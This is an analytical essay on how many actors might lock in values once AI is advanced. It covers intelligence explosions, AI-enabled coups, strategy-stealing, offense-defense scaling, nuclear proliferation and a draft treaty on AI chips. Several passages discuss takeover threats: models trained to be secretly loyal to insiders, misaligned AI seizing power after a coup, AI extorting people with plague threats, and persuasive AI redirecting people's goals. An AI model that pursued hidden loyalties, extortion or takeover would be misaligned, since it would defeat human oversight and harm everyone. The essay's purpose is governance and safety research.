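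England tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out, and no country got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project can keep secrets better than a whole economy can, and he points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become much rarer once AI does the research, because no human will know the important secrets. He thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a large head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

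Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian and that he is arguing by analogy. The analogy is weakest where ideas have to be turned into equipment. A navy benefits from a better design only after shipyards have built the ships. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold but manufacturing only tenfold, a four-month research lead may not give the leader time to build many weapons before rivals have the same designs.

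### Software, chips and factories

How many actors share in the gains also depends on what AI improves. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

- In a software intelligence explosion, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, and runs them on the chips that already exist.
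- In an AI-technology intelligence explosion, AI also designs better chips, which manufacturers then have to produce.
- In a full-stack intelligence explosion, AI and robots also increase the production of chips, for which they need more factories, machinery and energy.

A firm with enough chips could go through a software intelligence explosion largely inside its own data centres, without waiting for suppliers. Outsiders might not notice until the explosion was well under way. Davidson and his coauthors therefore expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default. A full-stack explosion would start more gradually and involve many countries and industries, so its benefits would be more widely spread. The argument for a single capable actor becomes much weaker if software improvements run out early or need much more computation for experiments than the leader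 has.

A full-stack explosion would not necessarily leave many capable actors. A country that makes an essential machine can prevent someone else from dominating by refusing to sell it, but this doesn't enable the country to impose its own values. If every participant depended on several others, there might for a time be no actor able to lock in values alone. This last point is an inference from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which is about the distribution of power.

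### From a temporary lead to permanent power

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to take over the world. Readers discussing Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have. One thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities while it still had a monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and industry, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third suggested that a government would refuse a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and destruction, whereas an AI indifferent to risk might accept it. Bostrom also thinks an AI system with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it to form a singleton than a human group would.

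The leader might not need to attempt anything so dramatic. It could instead try to reach MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, using each period of secure rule to prepare a longer one. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, seventeen periods cover more than a million years. But a regime with a 90% chance of surviving each period has only about a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen. If its risk of falling instead starts at 10% and halves each period, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. Escape velocity therefore requires each period to make the next one safer as well as longer.

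AI could plausibly help rulers entrench their power. Surveillance meant to stop attacks with cheap biological weapons would also protect rulers from rebellion, and very capable AI advisers could tell them how to stay in power. A group might at first only make sure that it stays in office, and begin to fix particular laws later. On this account, the decisive event could happen before anyone has developed the means of permanent control.

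MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds institutions that enforce their liberal ideas. Even then, the founders would be a poor example of capable actors, despite their influence. Their success would be mostly luck, since they had no means of ensuring that their country would become a superpower, let alone lead in AI.

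MacAskill allows that a world dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on what is valuable, but he thinks serious reflection would be less likely because a dictator would never have to listen to opposing arguments.

### Fewer states, but perhaps more people

The argument so far counts the states, alliances or firms that could dominate the others. Counting people gives a different answer. Grace notes that Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on an AI project from those who control it, who may be a much smaller group. She also points out that an AI system can be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if its developer sells copies to thousands of customers who use them for different purposes.

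Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the government running, and the public to put up with it. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could replace much of this cooperation, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

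One possibility is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a single leader. If AI does the work of soldiers and officials and takes its orders from a head of state or a general, that person no longer needs many people to cooperate. MacAskill's example in the Forethought essay is a Stalin who could train an AI to imitate him closely, then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

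People with enough control over how a developer trains its models might also make the models secretly loyal to them, while the models appear to serve everyone. A government that bought such systems would give part of its power to people it never chose.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few executives or officials can use the most capable AI. They could then get far better help with strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons research than anyone who might resist them. The faster AI improves, the greater the advantage a few months' lead would give them.

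*AI-Enabled Coups* is about seizing states, and most states could not lock in values for the whole world. Its argument applies to global lock-in only if the state already has a decisive advantage over others or gains one after the coup. But the risk factors for a coup would be strongest in the leading AI state, so a coup there could have consequences far beyond that country.

Whether AI reduces the number of capable actors can depend on whether states or individuals are counted. Suppose ten states could end the deliberation period. AI then gives one of them a decisive lead, but twenty people inside it could each use AI to seize control. The number of capable states has fallen from ten to one, while the number of independent decisions that could end deliberation has doubled. If each of the twenty people is as likely to act in a given year as each of the ten governments was, the yearly risk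 has roughly doubled too. The comparison is rough because insiders can watch and stop one another, and the first to succeed would probably remove the others' chance.

An attempted coup might also leave only the AI in charge. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control those systems at the same time. Misaligned AI would then have a good opportunity to take power for itself. More people may therefore be able to start such a coup than to keep the power it wins.

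Measures against coups can lower or raise the number of capable actors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers check models for hidden loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share access to their strongest systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly favours spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Spreading AI more widely would make it harder for one insider to overpower everyone else, but if the threshold for lock-in is fixed, some of those who gain access may become capable actors themselves.

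### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson rejects much of the case for a single dominant actor. He thinks MacAskill makes too much of the fact that AI systems need never die. Until recently people thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria constantly compete with one another. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly, and software "rots" even though it can last indefinitely.

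These examples show that immortality is not enough for stable values. They are less convincing when applied to an actor that already dominates the world. Software mostly stops working because the machines and programs around it change or because programmers alter it, and a dominant institution could prevent both. MacAskill's later essay combines immortality with AGI-enforced institutions and freedom from outside competition. Hanson also notes that any ruler of Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but values that lasted that long would still count as locked in.

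He is right that much then depends on how the actor comes to dominate. He thinks the only route MacAskill offers that might work is "foom", in which one AI system rapidly improves itself until it is more capable than all of humanity. His main reason for doubting foom, which Grace quotes, is that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He found that getting many details right mattered much more.

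AI could drive super-exponential growth through thousands of small improvements rather than one brilliant insight, and a country could gain from them without any single system taking over. If progress consists of many small improvements, as Hanson observes, rivals can discover many of them independently, which makes a lead harder to keep, although a spy who steals one of them gains very little.

MacAskill proposes norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson's last objection is that a central power strong enough to limit competition and promote reflection could itself lock in everyone's values, probably sooner than competition would. MacAskill answers that unrestrained competition favours whichever ideologies produce the greatest military power, and that these ideologies would try to eliminate the rest.

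If a small lead can become decisive, leaving the outcome to competition could also produce one dominant power, with less chance to choose which. But Bostrom concedes that if a singleton were bad, no rival state could overtake it, intervene in it or take in its refugees. Replacing ten capable actors with one reduces the risk to deliberation only if that one is less than ten times as likely to defect as each of the ten was. MacAskill gives some reason to worry about how likely that one would be to defect, because he expects the kind of people likely to become global dictators to be unusually prone to narcissism, psychopathy and sadism.

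## The view that relative power decides who is capable

If locking in values means overcoming everyone who would object, a capability doesn't give anyone the power to do it once everyone has it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the example of a sudden breakthrough in blocking nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power had it, that power might be able to conquer the world with its own missiles. If every country had it, a country with better conventional weapons might be able to conquer the world instead. When a capability spreads to everyone, it stops being an advantage, but some older advantage may then be decisive.

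### How the count changes when costs fall

Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion on AI, that each of twenty followers spends $100 million, and that a million dollars buys one unit of strength. The leader has 1,000 units and each follower has 100. If lock-in takes 500 units, regardless of how many others have, only the leader can lock in values. When costs fall to a tenth, the leader has 10,000 units and each follower has 1,000, so all 21 can.

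Now suppose an actor must be three times as strong as its strongest rival to lock in values. The leader is capable both before and after costs fall, and no follower ever is. If lock-in instead takes more strength than everyone else combined, nobody is capable at either time, because the followers together are twice as strong as the leader.

Only one actor can be stronger than every other, so thresholds like these allow at most one capable actor at a time, unless actors form coalitions. In the example, the leader and any six followers would outweigh the remaining fourteen, and any sixteen followers would outweigh the leader and the other four. The number of possible coalitions is very large, but falling costs don't change it.

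The result depends on whether the leader must be stronger by a certain ratio or by a fixed amount. The fall in costs leaves the leader ten times as strong as each follower, but it raises the difference between them from 900 units to 9,000. If occupying a country took 5,000 units more than its defenders had, cheaper technology would make the leader capable for the first time.

### Copying the strategies of a minority

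A small actor could still lock in its values if it could use its resources much more effectively than others use theirs. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) gives a reason to expect that it usually couldn't. He imagines that a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. If the AI grows rich by investing, for example, people can make the same investments. Suppose people split into 99 groups that each hold 1% of the resources. None of these groups is at a disadvantage to the AI, so each should gain an equal share of the influence, which gives people 99% in total.

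Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which is about games where the players' payoffs add up to one. Taylor finds good general strategies for coalitions with a majority of the players, but proves that smaller coalitions have none. In the game she uses for the proof, each player picks one of several actions, and the prize goes to those who picked the most popular one. With 1,000 players and 100 actions, 510 players could secretly agree on an action at random. Each of the other 490 would have a 1% chance of picking the same one, so together they could expect less than 1% of the prize, and the bare majority could expect the rest.

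Christiano is writing about AI alignment, but his assumption is also relevant to the long reflection. People who are still deliberating need the flexible influence he describes, because they don't yet know what they want to do with it. If the assumption holds, they lose little by waiting as long as they keep gathering resources as fast as everyone else. A defector with 1% of the world's resources would determine roughly 1% of the future. Christiano adds that a large coalition doesn't have to copy a minority, since it can stop the minority from doing something bad.

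This is much less reassuring if the defector starts with most of the resources. A majority can copy a minority's strategies, but a minority can't always copy a majority's, because some strategies consist of working with many people who share the same values. If one state held 60% of the world's power, the assumption would imply that it could keep its share, but not that everyone else could keep theirs. One commenter on Christiano's post agrees that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and avoided fighting among themselves would probably keep that share, but wonders how they would get into that position.

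### Where copying fails

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true and lists eleven ways it could fail. Several of them would let a small actor end the deliberation period.

People need working ecosystems, but an AI that cares only about making paperclips does not. It could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people might have no equivalent threat. Machines could also be vulnerable to people, since they depend on complex infrastructure. As an extreme measure, some people could go into cold storage for later revival. Christiano thinks this would work but will almost certainly not be necessary.

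Threats could also work between groups of people. If 99% of powerful agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the 1% could threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy, and Christiano says he could imagine such threats being a big problem. Actors who don't care whether the world survives can also take profitable risks that others would avoid. He is less worried about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident.

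These cases depend on a means of mass destruction, which requires a fixed level of capability. So even if domination requires relative power, cheap weapons might let a small actor extort part of the future or prevent anyone from having one. Extortion would be harder for an actor that cares about the future, because others might doubt that it would carry out the threat.

Persuasion could end deliberation without any violence. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by speaking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but a deliberation period would consist largely of people talking to one another. Christiano suggests that a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might be easier to spread than a subtler one. A small group with a simple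 ideology and very persuasive AI might then win everyone over. Once persuaded, the majority would have no reason to stop the group, and it could be hard to tell whether deliberation had failed or had reached its conclusion.

Christiano considers a failure to solve alignment the most important exception. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up wanting to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. A small developer could still end deliberation by building such an AI, but this would not lock in the developer's own values.

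Other exceptions would increase a small actor's share of influence without letting it decide for everyone. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs, it gets about 9% of the influence. Christiano thinks this is a one-time gain, and that the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. Actors with explicit goals may also find it easier to agree on a compromise and form an efficient coalition. But people who have not yet decided what they want could also pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of them, or divide the proceeds and negotiate later over how to use them. Institutions can also pursue goals that none of their members hold, but Christiano thinks they are currently much worse than people at defending themselves.

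The last two exceptions do not obviously help small actors. One is that values change between generations, so a sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future could have done little to bring them about. The other is that civilisations like this one may exist in simulations, which could make the best strategies very strange, though Christiano sees no particular reason why copying would then fail.

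Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the exceptions, objects in the comments that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI that defers to its users even when they are wrong might therefore lose to one that has no users. Christiano replies that users could ask for something as broad as flexible influence, and that their AI would know as much as misaligned systems do about which resources are worth having. This reply answers the objection only if people can safely leave the competition to their AI systems while they deliberate.

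Copying also takes time, so a surprise attack could destroy a majority before it can copy the attacker. The majority could attack first, but that would itself be a very large irreversible choice.

### When the leader's advantage disappears

Followers can also catch up if the leader stops improving. Pilz and colleagues use the term "performance ceiling" for a level beyond which more computation brings little or no further benefit. A ceiling can be technical, because a model has already extracted everything relevant from its training data, or practical, because further improvement is hardly worth having. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader would be of little use. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, it gains little from the performance effect, while the access effect continues to bring others closer.

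In the earlier example, suppose that strength beyond 2,000 units is useless. After the tenfold fall in costs, the leader has 2,000 useful units and each follower has 1,000. The leader is now only twice as strong as its nearest rival, so it cannot lock in its values if that takes three times a rival's strength. If costs then halve, all 21 actors are equally strong. The number of capable actors falls from one to zero, whereas under the fixed threshold of 500 units it rises from one to 21.

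The leader may keep its position for other reasons. When Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, it gave users a reason to stay even if a competitor's model was just as good. The leader can also use early profits to achieve economies of scale or exclude smaller competitors. Large investors can run more copies of a model than others can, and run them faster. In a zero-sum contest, even a tiny difference in performance can be worth a great deal, as when a financial trader acts slightly before everyone else.

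Pilz and colleagues do not discuss whether the capability needed for lock-in has an upper limit, and the question remains open. Some parts of that capability probably do have a limit. An institution that can already identify every face gains little from better face recognition, and it needs only a limited number of copies of its founding values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought that human-level AI would be good enough for an institution that had already disarmed its rivals.

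Gaining power over rivals is more like trading than reading digits, because however good both sides are, each benefits from being better than the other. That ability might reach a ceiling only at what MacAskill, in the Forethought essay on lasting influence, calls technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially everything it could. Even then, a follower with the same designs as the leader might have a tenth as many factories. A ceiling would therefore spread the means of keeping power more than it would take away the leader's means of gaining it.

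As actors approach a ceiling, a defender can rely less on having better technology than an attacker. Pilz and colleagues point out that security then depends largely on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

### How attack and defence change as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more but the ratio of their investments stays the same. They write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*. They show that the ratio an attacker needs can change with the amount both sides spend, although strategists often describe the balance with a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack for each dollar of defence.

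For example, suppose that a computer system has *N* unknown security flaws, and that each side finds a random selection of them in proportion to its effort. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number, until either side has found everything, is

*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to find nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to nine, and once the defender has found all 100, the attacker has none.

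Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border. Each point has room for one army per side, and breaking through takes more than twice the defender's local strength. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has two armies, the attacker sends one to each of two points, each defended by a fifth of an army, and 1.2 armies get through after losses. If each side has four, only 0.8 get through. If each has five, the defender can put half an army at every point, and nobody gets through.

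In both models, growth in investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. This happens whenever a small investment leaves gaps, a large enough one covers every point, full coverage of a point defeats an attack there, and an attack that fails at every point fails altogether. Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet these conditions. Suppose each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping one incoming missile. If each side fires ten missiles, two get through on average, and if each fires a hundred, twenty do. The defender can't fill the sky with missiles, because they would interfere with one another. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a large enough swarm might cover a target completely, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

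One argument against the idea that equal gains cancel out is that technological progress often has the same effect as more investment. Once software can find security flaws, for instance, running more copies of it costs little. Falling costs can therefore change the outcome of a conflict even if nobody's relative position changes.

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not discuss lock-in, but their analysis suggests that the number of capable actors could rise and then fall as technology gets cheaper. At some level of investment, attackers might have enough of an advantage to defeat rivals as strong as themselves. Several actors could then be capable at once, although only one could succeed. With further investment, defenders might cover every weak point, leaving no actor capable. This is speculative because the models cover only a single round of conflict between two sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave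 attacks with pathogens to future work, and complete coverage against those might require protecting almost everyone.

The years in between could be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons can deter an attack. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they need many weapons to keep the peace and any war is large. If attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly.

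### Competition can decide the future even if nobody is capable

Even if no actor can overcome the others, humanity may still fail to choose its future. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks something similar happened with the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less well nourished and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they usually won when the two groups fought over it. In future, competition might favour digital minds that work harder and lose any goals that interfere with work, until the world's main decision-makers no longer value what their predecessors did.

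Assadi describes three conditions, each of which could in principle prevent this:

- A world government could ban practices that give their users a military or economic advantage but that few people want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could allow separate states to agree on such bans and enforce them.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors without losing control of its own future.

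Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, successful coordination or a strong advantage for defence. If he is right, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are missing. If each had a 50% chance of being missing, given that the ones before it were missing, the lower bound would be 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Assadi does not endorse any particular numbers, and he leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first.

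The conditions differ greatly in how they affect the number of capable actors. A world government would be able to lock in values, and Assadi would count a future chosen by its leaders as humanity's choice, even if the leaders had barely deliberated. Coordination would suit the long reflection better, because it doesn't require any single member to be able to decide for the rest.

Coordination sometimes works without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishermen at Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along by one each day. They enforced the system themselves. States have more trouble making promises that others can trust. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly. The stronger country might then use its larger share to demand more. Assadi mentions a proposal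 for rival states to jointly build robots that would enforce their treaties, but each side might hide something in the design. In a 2015 programming contest with a disarmament scenario, the winner wrote innocent-looking inspection software that would accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

A defensive advantage requires no agreement. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers for so long partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Wealth can also matter less than the ability to deter an attack. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its political influence is far more than a twentieth of South Korea's because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether future technology will favour defence overall.

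### Many secure actors, each with its own values

Defence-dominance, in which holding territory or power is much easier and cheaper than taking it, would protect many actors from conquest. In the past it never lasted, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that it could last indefinitely if defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, when there would be no new weapons left to discover.

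Under defence-dominance, no actor could lock in values for the whole world by force, but any actor that held territory could lock in its own values there, provided it could also prevent rebellion. If a hundred groups each held 1% of all resources and ten of them stopped deliberating, the other ninety could continue with 90% of the resources. If any single group could decide for everyone, one of those ten would be enough to end deliberation everywhere. Defence-dominance would therefore make the number of groups that stopped deliberating less important than how much each of them held. It would also prevent the other ninety from intervening if one of the ten decided to mistreat its own population forever.

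The initial division of resources would matter a great deal because it could last indefinitely. MacAskill's main example is again the settlement of space. If star systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began could end up with nearly everything. If governments auctioned the systems, the richest bidders would have the advantage. A more principled allocation could also turn out badly if its principles were mistaken.

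People who wanted to keep deliberating would have to secure a share. They could claim star systems and decide later what to do with them, as Christiano's flexible influence would allow. But they would have to send their ships at about the same time as groups that had already made up their minds, or persuade those groups to wait.

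## The view that control of scarce inputs sets the number

No matter how cheap software, designs and robots become, the number of actors able to lock in values will not grow as long as one necessary input stays scarce and someone can track who has it. People who want to keep deliberating would then not have to persuade every rival to wait, because rivals without that input could not lock in their values.

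If the world has *S* units of the input and each attempt at lock-in takes *s* units, at most *S*/*s* actors can be capable at once. The limit rises if producers make more of the input, someone finds a substitute, or attempts come to need less of it. This assumes that lock-in takes a fixed amount of the input. If it instead requires superiority over others, an actor's share of the input matters more than the amount it holds.

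### Forecasts of nuclear weapons, and the record

Nuclear weapons are the obvious test, because many people tried to predict how far they would spread. On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then raised the figure to as many as 25 at some point in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had warned him in a memorandum of at least eight new nuclear powers within a decade. McNamara thought many more might follow, because production costs would fall to between a half and a fifth of their level at the time.

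In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) reviews six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and finds that most were too pessimistic, especially those from outside the intelligence agencies. In 1966 the British scholar Leonard Beaton thought the number of nuclear states could reach 32 by 1995. At the start of 2026 there were nine, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other private organisation has ever had a nuclear weapon.

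Some of these forecasts were partly warnings, which look wrong in hindsight if people heed them. A lecturer for Nuclear Policy 101 (2020) argues that Kennedy was describing what would happen if governments did nothing, and that they then acted. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a limited test ban, and in 1968 governments completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Beaton also allowed that arms control might change the course he predicted.

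The forecasters were better at identifying which states might build nuclear weapons than at predicting how many would. The eight states McNamara named were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Three of them have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and later gave them up. Forecasters also sometimes underestimated how quickly a state would build a weapon. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

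### What kept the number low

The scarce input for nuclear weapons is fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It has remained hard to make even though most of the original scientific secrets are out and much of the equipment is available on the black market. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts seventeen projects in which a government clearly committed to building a bomb. The first seven all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the next ten had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about seventeen years on average. If the technology had simply become easier, later projects should have been faster and failed less often.

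Hymans mainly blames bad management. In his account, the early projects succeeded because governments left scientists and engineers to run their own work, whereas many later ones suffered because rulers interfered in technical decisions and rewarded loyalty over competence. China did well under a general who protected his experts from politics. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. This explanation is compatible with the importance of fissile material, because bad management can ruin a project only if the work is difficult. Almost any project, however badly managed, could have built the glass-and-battery bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment.

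Cost limited the number of nuclear states less than McNamara expected. Iraq failed to build a bomb after spending ten times the hundred million dollars that George Tenet, a former CIA director, claimed was enough for anyone to become a nuclear power. Hymans also finds that the countries whose projects failed were richer per head, on average, than those that succeeded. Cost did limit the size of arsenals. The physicist Christopher Hohenemser pointed out in 1962 that long-range delivery systems were too expensive for most countries, and almost nobody expected a new nuclear state to match the superpowers. Cheaper bombs would therefore have added nuclear states, but none that could dominate the United States or the Soviet Union.

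Neither cost nor material explains why Canada, Sweden, Japan and West Germany never built a bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. In 1962 Beaton and his co-author John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to build one since 1957, and that Germany, Italy and Japan would be able to by 1966. Yusuf thinks the early forecasters went wrong partly because they treated technology, rather than intent, as the main cause of proliferation.

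Security guarantees gave many countries a reason not to build nuclear weapons. In a 1960 estimate, American intelligence analysts predicted that European countries would refrain from building bombs as long as they trusted the United States to defend them. The analysts also judged that West Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan preferred American cooperation to weapons of their own. Hymans adds that the bomb is useless for almost all military purposes, so a country gives up little by not building one.

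The Non-Proliferation Treaty's contribution is harder to judge. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea left. Hymans gives it only modest credit, because nuclear projects had already slowed down while inspections were still weak. Before the Gulf War of 1991, neither the inspectors nor Western intelligence knew about Iraq's large programme. But his argument is about states that tried to build a bomb and struggled, and it applies much less to states that never tried. The treaty may have kept some of those states from trying by assuring each one that its neighbours were abstaining too.

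### Why the nuclear case proves little

Hymans notes a common assumption that more than forty states could build a bomb within a few years if they wanted to, but he argues that many of them would fail. If the assumption is right, more than forty actors are capable in the sense that matters for lock-in, and few states have the bomb mainly because few wanted it. If Hymans is right, scarcity and difficulty explain more of why so few have it. The count of nine nuclear-armed states is consistent with either explanation, because it includes only states that had both the means and the will.

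No one can test how many states would have built a bomb during the Cold War without the guarantees or the treaty. Whether control succeeded also depends on the comparison, since nine nuclear states is far below the 25 Kennedy warned of but more than twice the four that existed in 1963. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the metaphor of proliferation has biased how American experts read the record by drawing attention to some parts and hiding others.

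Tracking the material was also difficult. In every forecast, American intelligence expected China's first device to use plutonium, because the country's uranium programme seemed to be lagging. But the device China tested in 1964 used highly enriched uranium.

A more basic difference is that nuclear weapons have not enabled any of the nine states to lock in its values for the whole world. Physics also made nuclear weapons unusually suited to control through scarce inputs. A bomb still takes several kilograms of fissile material, so *s* has stayed fairly stable for eighty years, while the computation needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling.

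### A proposed agreement on AI chips

The closest counterpart to fissile material in AI is the specialised chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty based on controlling these chips. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers' main concern is that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity, though they also mention the danger of permanent authoritarian lock-in. The treaty's effect on the number of capable actors has to be inferred from its rules.

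Control is plausible because a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but the researchers still think monitoring production is feasible.

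The agreement would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

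Exceptions would be possible for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The cap is deliberately below the amount of computation developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By then between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24, and many of them had published weights. Nobody can withdraw those weights, but a limit on further training would prevent large improvements to the models.

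Any chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Smaller clusters could stay where they were, and larger ones could keep running existing models under supervision.

Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate all the larger clusters. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Some actors would surely try to hide chips or work from countries outside the agreement. The proposed safeguards include intelligence gathering, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, and up to twenty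 short-notice inspections in each country per year.

### Why a cap on computation needs limits on research

A fixed cap on training computation weakens as algorithms become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would, after five years, match one that originally needed 243 times as many (3^5). If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the multiple would be 7,776 (6^5).

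After five years of threefold annual gains, the authorities would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^21 operations to keep its effect constant. That is below the level at which monitoring begins, and 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about three days. With sixfold annual gains, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about a day and a half. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

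Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. Steady gains would give the authorities time to adjust, but a sudden one might not. An approach other than deep learning might need far less computation from the start.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across many small, scattered clusters and on designing more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. Each government would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

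The researchers think such monitoring may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. However, they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could develop a new approach. A research ban would probably be better at slowing the steady stream of improvements than at preventing a single unexpected discovery.

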